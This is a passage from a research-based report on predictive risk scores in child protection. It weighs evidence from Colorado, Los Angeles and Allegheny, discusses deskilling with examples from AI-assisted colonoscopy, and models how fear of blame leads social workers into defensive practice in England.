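The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested this in a trial reported in *Better Together?*. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool. Grimon and Mills were not among them, but the trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, and the centre supplied the record of which families were in which group. A Princeton University research centre funded the trial.

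The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in one large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. A computer randomly selected half the households, and for those the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 after hearing the caller's account. The screen showed no score for the rest. Households stayed in the same group if someone referred them again. Workers didn't have to consult the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73% of cases where one was available.

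Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. The agency didn't compile these records, so they are much less circular than data on re-referrals and removals.

| Outcome | Change when the team could see a score | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions for injury | down 21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent and other high-priority admissions | down 13% | 0.112 |
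| Visits involving substance exposure or abuse | down 44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | down 16% | 0.585 |

All six measures in the index improved, but the evidence for any one of them is weak. The headline result, a fall in injuries, narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the combined index only just meets it. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial but did not specify how to combine them, although other ways of combining them gave broadly similar results. They found no clear effect on re-referrals or removals. In the Northampton County trial, by contrast, access to a score reduced later reports.

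Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the tool didn't lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores, so the improvement didn't come from more investigations. Teams seem to have investigated different children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team could see a score, compared with 6% when it couldn't. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool. This suggests that teams had become better at recognising who could safely be left alone, though this result too falls short of the usual standard.

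The teams' notes may explain how a score could improve decisions even when workers didn't follow it. When a score was available, teams were a little more likely to mention custody and the other children in the family. They were also more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, leaving them free to consider what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

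The researchers also accept that the number itself may not have mattered, because any prompt to consider a family's past might have had some of the same effect. The trial compared having a score with having none, so it can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of a reminder.

The trial provides some direct evidence on overrides. Without the tool, when teams didn't investigate children who would have scored 20, those children later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score of 20 and still decided not to investigate, harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. This suggests that those overrides were mostly good, and that forcing teams to investigate every family with a score of 20 would have achieved little. The difference is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07), and it concerns only the very top of the scale.

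There is moderate evidence that workers do better with a score than without one, but little evidence either way on whether they prevent more harm than the score would alone. The law wouldn't allow the algorithm to decide for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They had to guess how children would have fared under decisions nobody made, and they chose assumptions that favoured the rule. Workers with the score prevented slightly more harm than the simulated rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

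### The 23% figure from Los Angeles

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that in Los Angeles, deaths and near-deaths in the months after flagged investigations fell by a statistically significant 23% in pilot offices, compared with investigations at the same risk level in other offices. The figure appears in a July 2026 addendum to the model's technical report. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the four people who prepared the addendum, also developed the model.

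The county had asked for help after a child's death. The model uses 292 facts from child welfare records to predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years. In tests on past cases, 57% of children in the top tenth for risk entered foster care in that time, compared with 8% of the rest. The addendum mistakenly says that the model's AUC of 0.83 means it classified 83% of cases correctly. AUC measures how well the model ranks cases by risk.

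From August 2021, supervisors in three of the county's 19 offices received an alert when a new investigation was in the top tenth for predicted risk and involved a child aged ten or under. A supervisor might have 20 to 40 investigations open at once, and the alert was meant to direct her attention to the most complex. The model also scored investigations in the other 16 offices, but supervisors there didn't see the results. This is a strength of the study, because the researchers could compare families with similar predicted risk in offices with and without alerts.

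Los Angeles County's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) reported significant improvements in safety in its September 2024 announcement, *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, but gave no percentage. The analysis covered August 2021 to December 2023, and the county carried it out with the Children's Data Network, which Putnam-Hornstein co-directs. The county brought in Mathematica, a separate research firm, for staff feedback, according to DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022).

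Putnam-Hornstein has called the pilot a trial, but neither the announcement nor the addendum's account of the result describes choosing the offices at random. When the county later chose offices for its low-score scheme, it considered their leaders' readiness, among other things. If it did the same in 2021, the pilot offices may have been better run before the alerts began. There were only three pilot offices, so a new manager or a change at a local hospital could also explain some of the difference. The addendum reports the 23% without a margin of error or the number of deaths and near-deaths behind it. A comparison of the same offices before August 2021 would also help.

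Even if the whole 23% is real, it would be due to extra supervision as well as to the model that directed it. The alert came with instructions to supervise the case more closely. Flagged investigations in the pilot offices involved more staff contacts, and workers consulted more people who knew the family. Supervision targeted this way could well save lives. A better test in Los Angeles is now unlikely, because by June 2026 the county had extended the alerts to all but one of its 19 offices, with the last due to start late that summer, and it no longer has a comparison group.

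### Racial disparity

The best-known evidence that workers correct a score comes from Allegheny. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

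The 20-point gap comes from a rule that the county never used, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tool made Allegheny's decisions more or less equal than before. Showing that requires a comparison with workers who had no score. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that racial gaps in screening, case openings and removals narrowed after the county introduced the tool. Both findings can be true, because a score could produce a wide gap on its own and still help workers narrow theirs. But two of the study's three researchers had helped develop the tool, and something else might have changed in the county over the same period.

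A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement either. As with the racial differences in English councils' decisions, the gap could reflect greater need or prejudice, and it is hard to separate the two using the agency's own records. Cheng and colleagues' results were also less clear on accuracy than on disparity.

The Colorado trial has hospital records to help with this, but its whole sample included only 170 Black children. Without the tool, workers investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. *Better Together?* reports a gap of 60 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of 20 points across all Black children in the same group, and some of the comparisons involve as few as 23 children. With the tool, the rates were about the same, and Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm to the Black children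 with low scores. This is encouraging, but another county could easily get a different result.

In Grimon and Mills's simulation, following the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did. Workers and the score may therefore have corrected each other's mistakes about different families, as they should in a good partnership. The tool also seemed to narrow the gaps in harm between groups of children, but Grimon and Mills couldn't rule out chance. They had earlier reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but withdrew it after finding that their statistical software had mishandled the comparison.

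Income may be a greater worry than race. Haim and Vaithianathan describe two other American studies in which agencies used scores after the decision to investigate. Parker and colleagues found that investigations of poorer families rose in some counties while disparities fell in others. Eiermann studied 121 counties and found narrower racial gaps but possibly more intervention in poor families. Los Angeles County reports no increase in racial disparities, and its announcement doesn't mention income.

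### From American hotlines to English referral teams

A score can help a worker only if it contains information, so the difference between the Colorado and English models matters. The Colorado developers trained their model on about 500,000 records of children referred across the state, and its AUC was 0.76. The English pilot had the records of one council at a time, and none of its models met the standard the researchers had set. A poor score could leave a good social worker's decisions no better, or make them worse.

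The setting also differs. A screening worker in an English council may be alone at her desk when she sees a flag. In Colorado, about five people discussed each referral until they agreed, and they considered the score after someone had read out the caller's account. Equity improved more with larger teams on some measures, though the comparison wasn't randomised. Managers had also told the Colorado workers what went into the score and trained them, with examples, not to decide on it alone.

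American hotline staff mostly decide whether to investigate, while screening workers in England can also offer early help. A score might help English workers choose between early help and an assessment, but the American trials don't test that.

The Los Angeles pilot is in one respect closer to an English flag that stays on the case file, because supervisors saw the alert while a social worker was already visiting the family. This suggests that a score could be used only to help a manager with 30 open cases choose which to discuss first. A wrong flag would then take up some of her time rather than lead to an unnecessary investigation, though it could still affect how she and the social worker see the family.

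The finding most likely to carry over to English councils is that experienced staff don't simply do what a score suggests. Snow's interviews, the wrong scores in Allegheny and the Colorado trial all support it, in different settings. But a council may not need a prediction to get the benefits that Grimon and Mills found. If the score helped mainly by sparing workers a search through old records, software that summarises a family's history might help as much without giving Kelly a score. A council could test this by giving some teams the gathered records and others the same records with a score. Neither the Colorado trial nor the Los Angeles pilot made that comparison.

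## Deskilling: whether relying on scores weakens judgment

Many of the Allegheny hotline staff who investigated families despite wrongly low scores must have learned to screen referrals without the scoring tool, since the study of those scores ended about 16 months after it arrived. Later recruits may lack that advantage. A council that uses risk scores for ten years will have screening workers, and perhaps managers, who have never done the job without them.

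Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. Some experienced doctors in Poland may have lost skill this way. The Hospitalist reports that doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies found fewer growths unaided after they began working with AI. Philip Gillingham, a social work researcher at the University of Queensland, was concerned that recruits who learn child protection with decision tools might never acquire the skills it requires.

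Deskilling can also mean that an employer takes decisions away from workers who could still make them well. Harry Braverman made this use of the word familiar in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a book about how managers break skilled work into simpler steps. Allegheny's rules do something similar on a small scale, because a hotline worker needs a supervisor to change a preset decision to investigate, however good her judgment is. The county could restore her discretion by changing a rule, but restoring a lost skill would be harder.

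Employers have a reason to take such decisions away from workers. In *An Ecological Model for High-Risk Professional Decision-Making in Mental Health*, Regehr, Enosh and Bosk (2021) say that even highly trained professionals predict risk very inaccurately, and that many jurisdictions have imposed standard tools as a result. If a worker's forecasts were poor, families may lose little when a tool makes them instead, but they could lose much more if the tool also determines how to respond.

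### Whether social workers learn from outcomes

The usual argument that scores cause deskilling goes like this:

1. Judgment improves when a worker forms a view of a case and later learns how it turned out.
2. A score that arrives early removes the need to form a view.
3. So workers who rely on early scores don't develop good judgment.

Research on expertise supports the idea that people learn this way. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it becomes skilled only when the situation contains reliable cues and people have enough practice and feedback to learn them.

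Social workers' forecasts mostly don't meet these conditions. A social worker who closes a referral or passes a case to another team may never find out what happened afterwards.

The main exception is when a child dies or is seriously injured through a parent's or carer's actions or inaction. In most child protection systems, this leads to an inquiry, according to Gillingham and Whittaker in *How Can Research and Theory Enhance Understanding of Professional Decision-Making*. Social workers therefore get their most detailed feedback on the worst cases, and hardly any on the families they were right to leave alone.

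New national standards do little about this. The Department for Education's *Child and family social worker early career standards* (2026) set out what social workers in England should be able to do by the end of their first two years, and apply from April 2027. New workers will have to learn to re-evaluate their hypotheses, reflect on feedback and draw lessons from reviews of serious cases. But the standards don't require workers to write down forecasts and check them against outcomes, and they don't mention risk scores.

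The argument about deskilling is weaker if social workers weren't getting feedback on their forecasts, because relying on a score then can't deprive them of much learning. That lack of feedback would be a shortcoming in social work, and it would also help explain why Meindl and Wilkins found no clear link between years of experience and accuracy.

But forecasting is only one part of professional judgment, and social workers get much quicker feedback on other parts. A social worker can see within seconds that a question has made Kelly defensive. She may learn the same afternoon whether the school confirms Kelly's account, and her supervisor can point out that she forgot to speak to Jordan alone. She can improve these skills with practice. A score would probably weaken them only if it changed what she did on visits, for instance if she stopped asking open questions because she thought she already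 knew what was wrong.

Whether a score removes the need to form a view depends on when and how the worker sees it. The Colorado teams still had to discuss each referral and agree on what to do. A newly qualified worker alone at a screening desk, with a flag on the screen and thirty referrals waiting, has much less reason to work out her own view, and even less if the software has already filled in a decision. The deskilling argument is therefore most convincing for new staff at screening, and much of the problem would be addressed if they wrote down their own estimate before seeing the score.

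### Decision tools in Queensland

Most of the child protection evidence on deskilling concerns checklists. Queensland began introducing the Structured Decision Making tools in December 2004 and had the full set in electronic use by March 2007, according to a Queensland Parliament document. In *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision Making Tools*, an ethnography, Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) studied how practitioners in the state's Department of Child Safety used four of the tools in their daily work, at intake and during investigations. They found that practitioners didn't use the tools as the designers had intended, and concluded that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

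In 2011 Gillingham wrote again about new workers, who found the tools most useful because they didn't yet have the experience to know what to do. But he argued that the tools might also impair their professional development. A novice can fill in a form correctly without understanding why its questions matter, and if nobody asks her to explain her reasoning, she may still not understand five years later. He thought the effect depended a lot on how an organisation introduced the tools and how it regarded them in relation to workers' own expertise.

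But Gillingham (2009) also reported that practitioners didn't use one of the tools, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, to help them make decisions. To them it was "just another form to fill in". It's not obvious how a form could stop workers learning to make decisions if they ignore it when they decide.

There are three possible explanations. Some of the other tools may have had more influence, especially on new staff. Filling in forms also takes time that a novice could spend with families or an experienced colleague. A manager who has a completed form may not ask how the novice reached her conclusion. The last two explanations don't require anyone to defer to a tool. If they are right, workload and poor supervision caused the damage, and a council could avoid it while still using scores.

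Gillingham's ethnography is also limited as evidence about skill, because he had no measure of how well practitioners judged cases before the tools arrived, or of how well they would have judged them without the tools. When he published his findings in 2009, the full set of tools had been in use for only about two years, a short time to see how expertise develops. The practitioners he studied thought that additional higher education would improve decisions more than the tools did. They may well have been right, but their view may also reflect a common preference for training over forms.

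The department's 2008 review of the tools used at intake was more favourable. It consulted staff and others, including the tools' developer, and reported that the tools were "well supported". That support doesn't show that the tools help staff learn, though, and novices might like a tool because it spares them from thinking. Queensland has kept the approach. *Structured Decision Making*, a Queensland Department of Families, Seniors, Disability Services and Child Safety policy in operation since April 2025, has staff use the tools together with their professional judgment.

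Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making About Neglect?* (2025), a literature review, includes only three studies of how assessment tools affect decisions about neglect, and the reviewers considered the evidence too scarce for a clear conclusion. Workers using a tool that emphasised future risk were more likely to pass neglect cases on for continuing support than cases of other maltreatment. Training didn't make practice consistent. Some social workers said standardisation got in the way of a full analysis, while others left parts of the tools blank.

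### Standardised recording in England

English social workers had a similar experience with the Integrated Children's System, a government-backed scheme of electronic records with standard forms and fixed deadlines. Karen Broadhurst, David Wastell, Sue White and colleagues observed children's services at work and reported in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'* (2010) that staff with too many referrals and too little time took shortcuts, such as sending a referral back for more information or directing the family to another agency. The researchers argued that the system, which was meant to prevent mistakes, had made some more likely.

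White, Christopher Hall and Sue Peckover had earlier argued, in *The Descriptive Tyranny of the Common Assessment Framework* (2009), that the headings on a standard assessment form made it harder to tell a family's story. Many kinds of professionals used the form with children. In Kelly's case, the arrears would go under one heading and the boyfriend under another. A reader might not notice that she lost her job, fell behind with the rent and then let him move in because he could pay it. Writing out these events in order makes a worker think about what led to what, and a worker who only fills in boxes gets less practice at this.

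But these researchers mostly watched capable people struggle with deadlines and forms. That is closer to losing discretion than to losing skill, since the same people might have done good assessments with more time. Nobody tested how they would have done without the forms.

A computed score takes the worker almost no time, so it shouldn't keep her from families as the English recording forms did. But she can learn from a checklist which facts count, while a bare score of 17 doesn't show her why this family scored higher than the last one. If she guesses at the reasons, as Allegheny's hotline workers did, she may learn something false. Even if Gillingham was right about Queensland's tools, his findings therefore can't show how much skill workers would lose by using a risk score.

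### Measurements from colonoscopy

Measuring deskilling requires testing people without the tool after they have worked with it. None of the trials of risk scores in child protection did this, and there appears to be no direct measurement of skill loss among social workers. The best evidence comes from AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which software marks suspicious spots on the screen as a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

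Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the Polish study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, in 2025. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025), it covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and others several months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. AI exposure was also associated with lower detection after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

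This was an observational study, so something else may have changed when the AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Busier clinics, for example, could also lead doctors to miss more.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

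| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. When it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

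But the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The low end of that range would be a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

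The studies also differed in whether AI was still in use. The Polish doctors were using it for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it on others, whereas in Norway it was no longer in use at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and end once people stop using the tool. A council with risk scores would be more like the Polish clinics, because its workers would still see scores for most families but have to judge those with very few records without one.

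A risk score could have a larger or smaller effect on skill than AI in colonoscopy. A doctor can look at the spot the software marked, and a laboratory can examine the tissue she removes, so she finds out fairly soon whether it was an adenoma. A social worker who sees a flag has nothing comparable to inspect. She may have less forecasting skill to lose, but if she did lose some, she and her manager would probably not notice.

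In the Colorado trial, the same teams dealt with families with and without scores for about 16 months. If using scores had made the teams worse at judging families who had no score, that comparison group would have done worse and the tool would have looked better than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but Grimon and Mills couldn't rule it out by comparing the two groups of families, because every team saw scores.

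An English council could test for deskilling fairly cheaply. Before introducing a score, it could ask screening workers to judge a set of old referrals with known outcomes, and a year later ask them to judge a similar set without scores. Workers in a council that doesn't use scores would do the same, so that researchers could separate the tool's effect from ordinary learning. Including new recruits in both councils would show whether they were failing to acquire the skill, as well as whether experienced staff were losing it.

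### Drafting software

For most English social workers, the effect of software that writes up their visits is a more immediate question than the effect of risk scores. Research in Practice, which provides research and training to nearly 200 member bodies, says in its *2025-26 year in review* that it published a report that year on the emerging use of AI in social work education and practice. It also lists analysis and critical thinking in assessment among its popular workshop topics. Employers evidently want to strengthen these skills, but the demand for workshops doesn't show that AI is weakening them.

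Drafting software and risk scores could weaken different skills. Many people work out what they think by writing it down. If Kelly's social worker has to explain in her own words why the bruise worries her, she may realise that the dates don't fit. If she only corrects an assessment drafted by software, she may miss this, even though she hasn't seen a risk score. With a risk score, she still writes the assessment herself, but she may have been given the conclusion before she starts. A council could therefore learn little about one tool from evidence that the other is harmless.

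### Tools as training

Tools might also build skill. Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues (2017), in *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare*, interviewed 30 frontline practitioners at three non-government agencies in Queensland. The practitioners used various tools and frameworks and generally found them supportive. However, they worked in a different part of the system from the staff in the earlier ethnography, and someone can find a tool supportive without learning from it. Still, a newly qualified worker has to learn that rough handling is more dangerous for a baby than for a ten-year-old, and a checklist with a space for each child's age is one way to remind her.

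English researchers have tried a tool meant specifically to help with analysis. *The SAAF Study*, a 2014 trial protocol, starts from the view that social workers are good at gathering information but struggle to analyse it. Six children's services departments took part, and social workers in the teams using the tool were to have two days' training. The main outcome was child maltreatment, so the trial was designed to test whether the tool made children safer, not whether social workers would reason better after they stopped using it.

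*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught the AI-trained doctors to look more carefully. Those doctors did take about a minute longer on average, although many of the timings were missing.

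This result is less reliable than the 6,000 patients make it seem, because there were only six doctors and they weren't randomly assigned to a type of training. One unusually good doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap. But the result shows that people can learn with a tool and still manage without it.

A risk score could help train social workers if it came with feedback. A worker would record her own forecast, see the score, and find out a year later what had happened. This would give her the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for skilled judgment, and that most social workers have never had for their forecasts.

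A worker would need many cases to learn whether her forecasts are overconfident. If the outcomes she gives an 80% chance happen 60% of the time, the margin of error on her record after ten such forecasts would be about 30 percentage points either way, so she couldn't rule out bad luck. After 24, it would still be about 20 points. A screening worker might make that many in a few months, but a social worker with 20 families could take years. Her team could get an answer sooner by pooling its forecasts, though this would only reveal habits that the team shared.

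The feedback a worker gets also has to be about what happened to the family, not how close her estimate came to the score. If she practises matching the score, she will learn to make the model's mistakes, and her estimate will then add less information to the score.

A social worker who gets feedback only from council records would mostly learn to predict what her council does. She would learn more about harm to children from hospital records or from follow-up visits to families in a sample of closed cases, but a council would find this information much harder to obtain.

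## Defensive practice: acting on a flag to avoid blame

A social worker with good judgment may still act against it if she expects blame for a mistake. Suppose Kelly's worker has visited twice, spoken to the school and concluded that the family needs only advice on the rent arrears. She has read the flag on the file, thinks it is wrong and could explain why. But she pictures having to tell an inquiry a year from now why she closed a flagged case, so she asks her manager for a section 47 enquiry.

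Defensive practice means acting mainly to protect oneself or one's organisation from blame, rather than to serve the child. A defensive worker may act on a flag even though it hasn't changed their view of the family, whereas an anchored worker thinks the family is more dangerous than the evidence suggests. Reminding staff that a flag is wrong six times out of ten might help an anchored worker, but it would do little for Kelly's worker, who already thinks this flag is wrong.

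Defensive practice is hard to tell from justified caution because both can lead to the same enquiry. One test is whether the worker would do the same thing if nobody else would ever read the file. But most people have mixed motives, and a worker who has spent years being careful both to protect children and to avoid blame may not know the answer.

### What a defensive worker does

The easiest defensive step is to refer the family on. A screening worker who sees the flag but thinks the call about Jordan is minor can still pass it to the assessment team, so that someone else has to decide whether to close it. A section 47 enquiry gives the worker more protection, because it is the most serious investigation a council can make without going to court, and nobody could later say the worker had ignored the warning.

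A worker can also keep a case open to avoid blame. Leaving Mia's child protection plan in place for another six months requires very little, while ending it requires someone to say that she is safe enough without it. If the flag is still on her file, the worker may never feel comfortable closing the case.

Finally, she can use her case notes to protect herself. She writes that she discussed the flag with her manager, considered the risk and will keep it under review, although none of this changes what anyone does for the children. Good records matter, and the next social worker may need to know why this one discounted the flag. But writing for a possible inquiry can take up an afternoon that she could have spent with a family.

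### How blame lowers the threshold for acting

Let *C* be the cost of acting when the child would have been fine, including the family's distress and the staff time. Let *M* be the cost of doing nothing when the child then comes to harm. If the probability of harm is *p*, and acting would prevent it, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C* and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

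*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If missing harm is nine times as bad as acting needlessly, the threshold for acting is a 10% chance of harm. Suppose a worker's own incentives usually match this ratio, because she cares about children and expects a normal amount of criticism if she gets a case wrong.

A recorded flag could change this. If a child is harmed after a worker closes an unflagged case, the worker can say there was little warning. If the case was flagged, the file contains a dated warning. Suppose the extra blame she expects adds 40 times *C* to *M*, raising it to 49 times *C*. Her threshold then falls to 1/50, or 2%.

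Kelly's worker put the chance of harm at 1% after her visits. If the flag multiplies her odds by six, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, her estimate should rise to just under 6%. That is below 10%, so she should close the case if she considers only the effects on the children and the family. But it is above 2%, so she has a reason to act to protect herself from blame. She therefore opens an enquiry that she thinks the family doesn't need, even though she has weighed the flag correctly as evidence.

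A low score could have the opposite effect, because a worker who can point to it may expect less criticism if she closes the case and something goes wrong. If this lowered the weight she gives a miss to four times *C*, her threshold would rise to 20%.

| Situation | *M* as the worker feels it | Threshold | If she estimates 6% | If she estimates 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 9*C* | 10% | Closes | Acts |
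| Recorded flag | 49*C* | 2% | Acts | Acts |
| Recorded low score | 4*C* | 20% | Closes | Closes |

The last case could be the more dangerous one. If Mia has an unexplained bruise and her social worker thinks there is a 15% chance of serious harm, the worker should act whatever the score.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much extra blame English social workers expect when they close a flagged case. If a flag only doubled *M* from nine to 18 times *C*, the threshold would fall to about 5%, and Kelly's worker would still act, though only just. The formula describes the pressure on a worker in a borderline case better than it describes what she may lawfully do, because the legal test for a section 47 enquiry does not include her fear of criticism.

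The formula also assumes that acting always prevents the harm. Suppose an enquiry would do so only half the time. The benefit to the child then falls from nine times *C* to 4.5 times, and the proper threshold rises to about 18%. The worker's threshold hardly changes, at 2.2%, because an enquiry protects her from blame for ignoring the flag even when it fails to protect the child. On the same figures, an extra meeting that did nothing for Mia would still be worthwhile for the worker once she put the chance of harm above about 2.4%. Fear of blame therefore distorts decisions most when the action is least useful, which may be why so much defensive work consists of meetings and paperwork.

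Blame can still be useful. A worker who faced no criticism for missing harm might be careless, and some fear of having to explain herself may make her ring the GP on a Friday afternoon. Blame becomes a problem when workers face much more of it for one kind of mistake than the other, and the difference in harm doesn't justify the gap.

### Fear and blame in English social work

English social workers have good reason to think they can be blamed severely for missing harm. In November 2008, after the trial over the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler in the London borough of Haringey, *The Sun* campaigned for the social workers involved to lose their jobs. The government removed the council's director of children's services. Applications for care orders rose sharply across England over the following months. Some of those applications may have been defensive, but the rise alone doesn't prove it,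 because councils may also have realised that they had been leaving children in danger for too long.

Munro's 2011 review concluded that organisational culture at the time made defensive practice more likely. Whittaker and Havard (2015), in *Defensive practice as ‘fear-based’ practice*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to what it looked like day to day. They held three focus groups with a total of 90 final-year social work students.

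According to the National Elf Service's *Something old, something new*, a summary of the study on a website about research for practitioners, participants described defensive practice as "part of the culture" of an agency, or as something they had picked up from other practitioners without questioning it, rather than as a deliberate process. This is a problem for any account, including the threshold calculation, in which a worker weighs up her chances of being blamed. A new recruit may open an enquiry on every flagged family because everyone in the office does. She would be following a defensive rule without fearing blame herself, so telling her not to be afraid would make no difference.

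The participants were students, so the study is better evidence of what new social workers expect and absorb than of how often experienced ones act defensively. The groups also averaged 30 people, which is large for discussing something people may be ashamed of.

Practising social workers report similar pressure. Community Care's *Two-thirds of social workers say their practice is influenced by fear* concerns fear of the media. One practitioner described the constant pressure of "always 'covering yourself'" and said that she and others kept notepads by their beds for things they remembered in the night. But practice influenced by fear doesn't always go against a child's interests. If fear wakes a social worker in the night and she remembers to check on a baby, the baby may be safer.

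Defensive practice can also make families less willing to work with social workers, as the National Elf Service points out. A practitioner in the Community Care survey said that families were often suspicious of social workers and afraid of meeting one for the first time. If Kelly goes through an enquiry that even her own social worker thought unnecessary, it may harm her standing with the school and the neighbours, and she may stop ringing the council when things go wrong. The council would then know less about Jordan and Mia, so an enquiry opened as a precaution could leave them at greater risk.

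This evidence shows that fear of blame was already common in English social work, so a risk flag would add to an existing pressure. None of the evidence concerns risk flags, so it doesn't show how much they would add.

### What happens when there is a tool

Gillingham's research in Queensland suggests that staff can use a decision tool to protect themselves without believing in it. He found that practitioners used the tools to show accountability and regarded one of them as just another form to fill in. A worker who has already decided what to do can complete a form to show that she followed the procedure. This may be harmless when she controls the answers, but she doesn't control a risk score. If the score conflicts with her decision, she has to change the decision or leave the conflict on record.

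Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures and incentives were among the factors affecting how much workers at the Allegheny hotline relied on the score. The pressure is understandable because, under the county's rules, a supervisor who approves closing a flagged referral has their name on the decision if a child later comes to harm.

Yet in the first two years, Allegheny supervisors followed the default to investigate only 61% of the time. If fear of blame alone had decided these cases, the figure should have been much closer to 100%. Staff would presumably have investigated some of those families anyway, so the share they investigated only because of the flag must have been even smaller. They may have felt the pressure and resisted it, or they may have trusted the county to support them. Staff in an English council might not feel as free to disagree, particularly just after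 a child's death there.

The Colorado trial is also mildly reassuring, because teams that could see scores didn't investigate the highest-scoring children more often than teams that couldn't. But about five people shared each decision, and leaving a flagged family alone is probably easier when four colleagues have agreed to it.

The American field trials recorded whether staff investigated, but they didn't measure defensive referrals. A worker might investigate because the score reasonably changed her mind, because she anchored on it, or because she feared blame. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what she believed as well as what she did.

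A vignette experiment could test, at little cost, whether social workers act on a flag to avoid blame. All of them would read the same referral with the same flag, estimate the probability of harm and say what they would do. Half would be told that the flag would stay on the case file, where a later inquiry could find it, and half that the council would delete it after the decision. If both groups gave the same estimates but the first opened more enquiries, the extra enquiries would be defensive. The same test with a low score could show whether a permanent record made social workers more willing to close a case. Social workers may fear blame less in an experiment than at work, so the results would probably understate the effect.

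### Section 47 enquiries in England

If defensive practice were spreading, one might expect councils to carry out more enquiries and to find children who needed protection in a smaller share of them. This has happened in England. The Department for Education's *Children in need* statistics, published in October 2025, record 230,590 section 47 enquiries by councils in the year to March 2025, the most since the series began in 2013.

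| | Year to March 2020 | Year to March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 642,980 | 632,830 | down 1.6% |
| Section 47 enquiries | 201,000 | 230,590 | up 14.7% |
| Initial child protection conferences | 77,470 | 72,100 | down 6.9% |
| Conferences per 100 enquiries | 39 | 31 | down 8 |
| Children on protection plans on 31 March | 51,510 | 49,420 | down 4.1% |

In 2013 there were 47 conferences for every 100 enquiries. The release doesn't include the share of enquiries that end without a child protection plan, but it was probably at least 69% in the latest year, because a child normally goes on a plan only after a conference and some conferences end without one. This figure is approximate, since a conference in April may follow an enquiry in March. The Department for Education is due to publish figures for the year to March 2026 in October 2026.

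Enquiries were rising without risk scores, so the trend can't be attributed to the scores. The ratio of conferences to enquiries has been falling across England since 2013. Only a handful of councils are known to have used scores in that time, so any effect of flags there would be hard to see in a national total.

It isn't clear that the trend shows defensive practice. The purpose of an enquiry is to find out whether a suspicion is right, and many suspicions will be wrong. If 10% is the proper threshold, nine out of ten enquiries into families at the threshold will prove unnecessary, even though each was the right decision. A council where nearly every enquiry led to a plan would probably be missing a lot of children.

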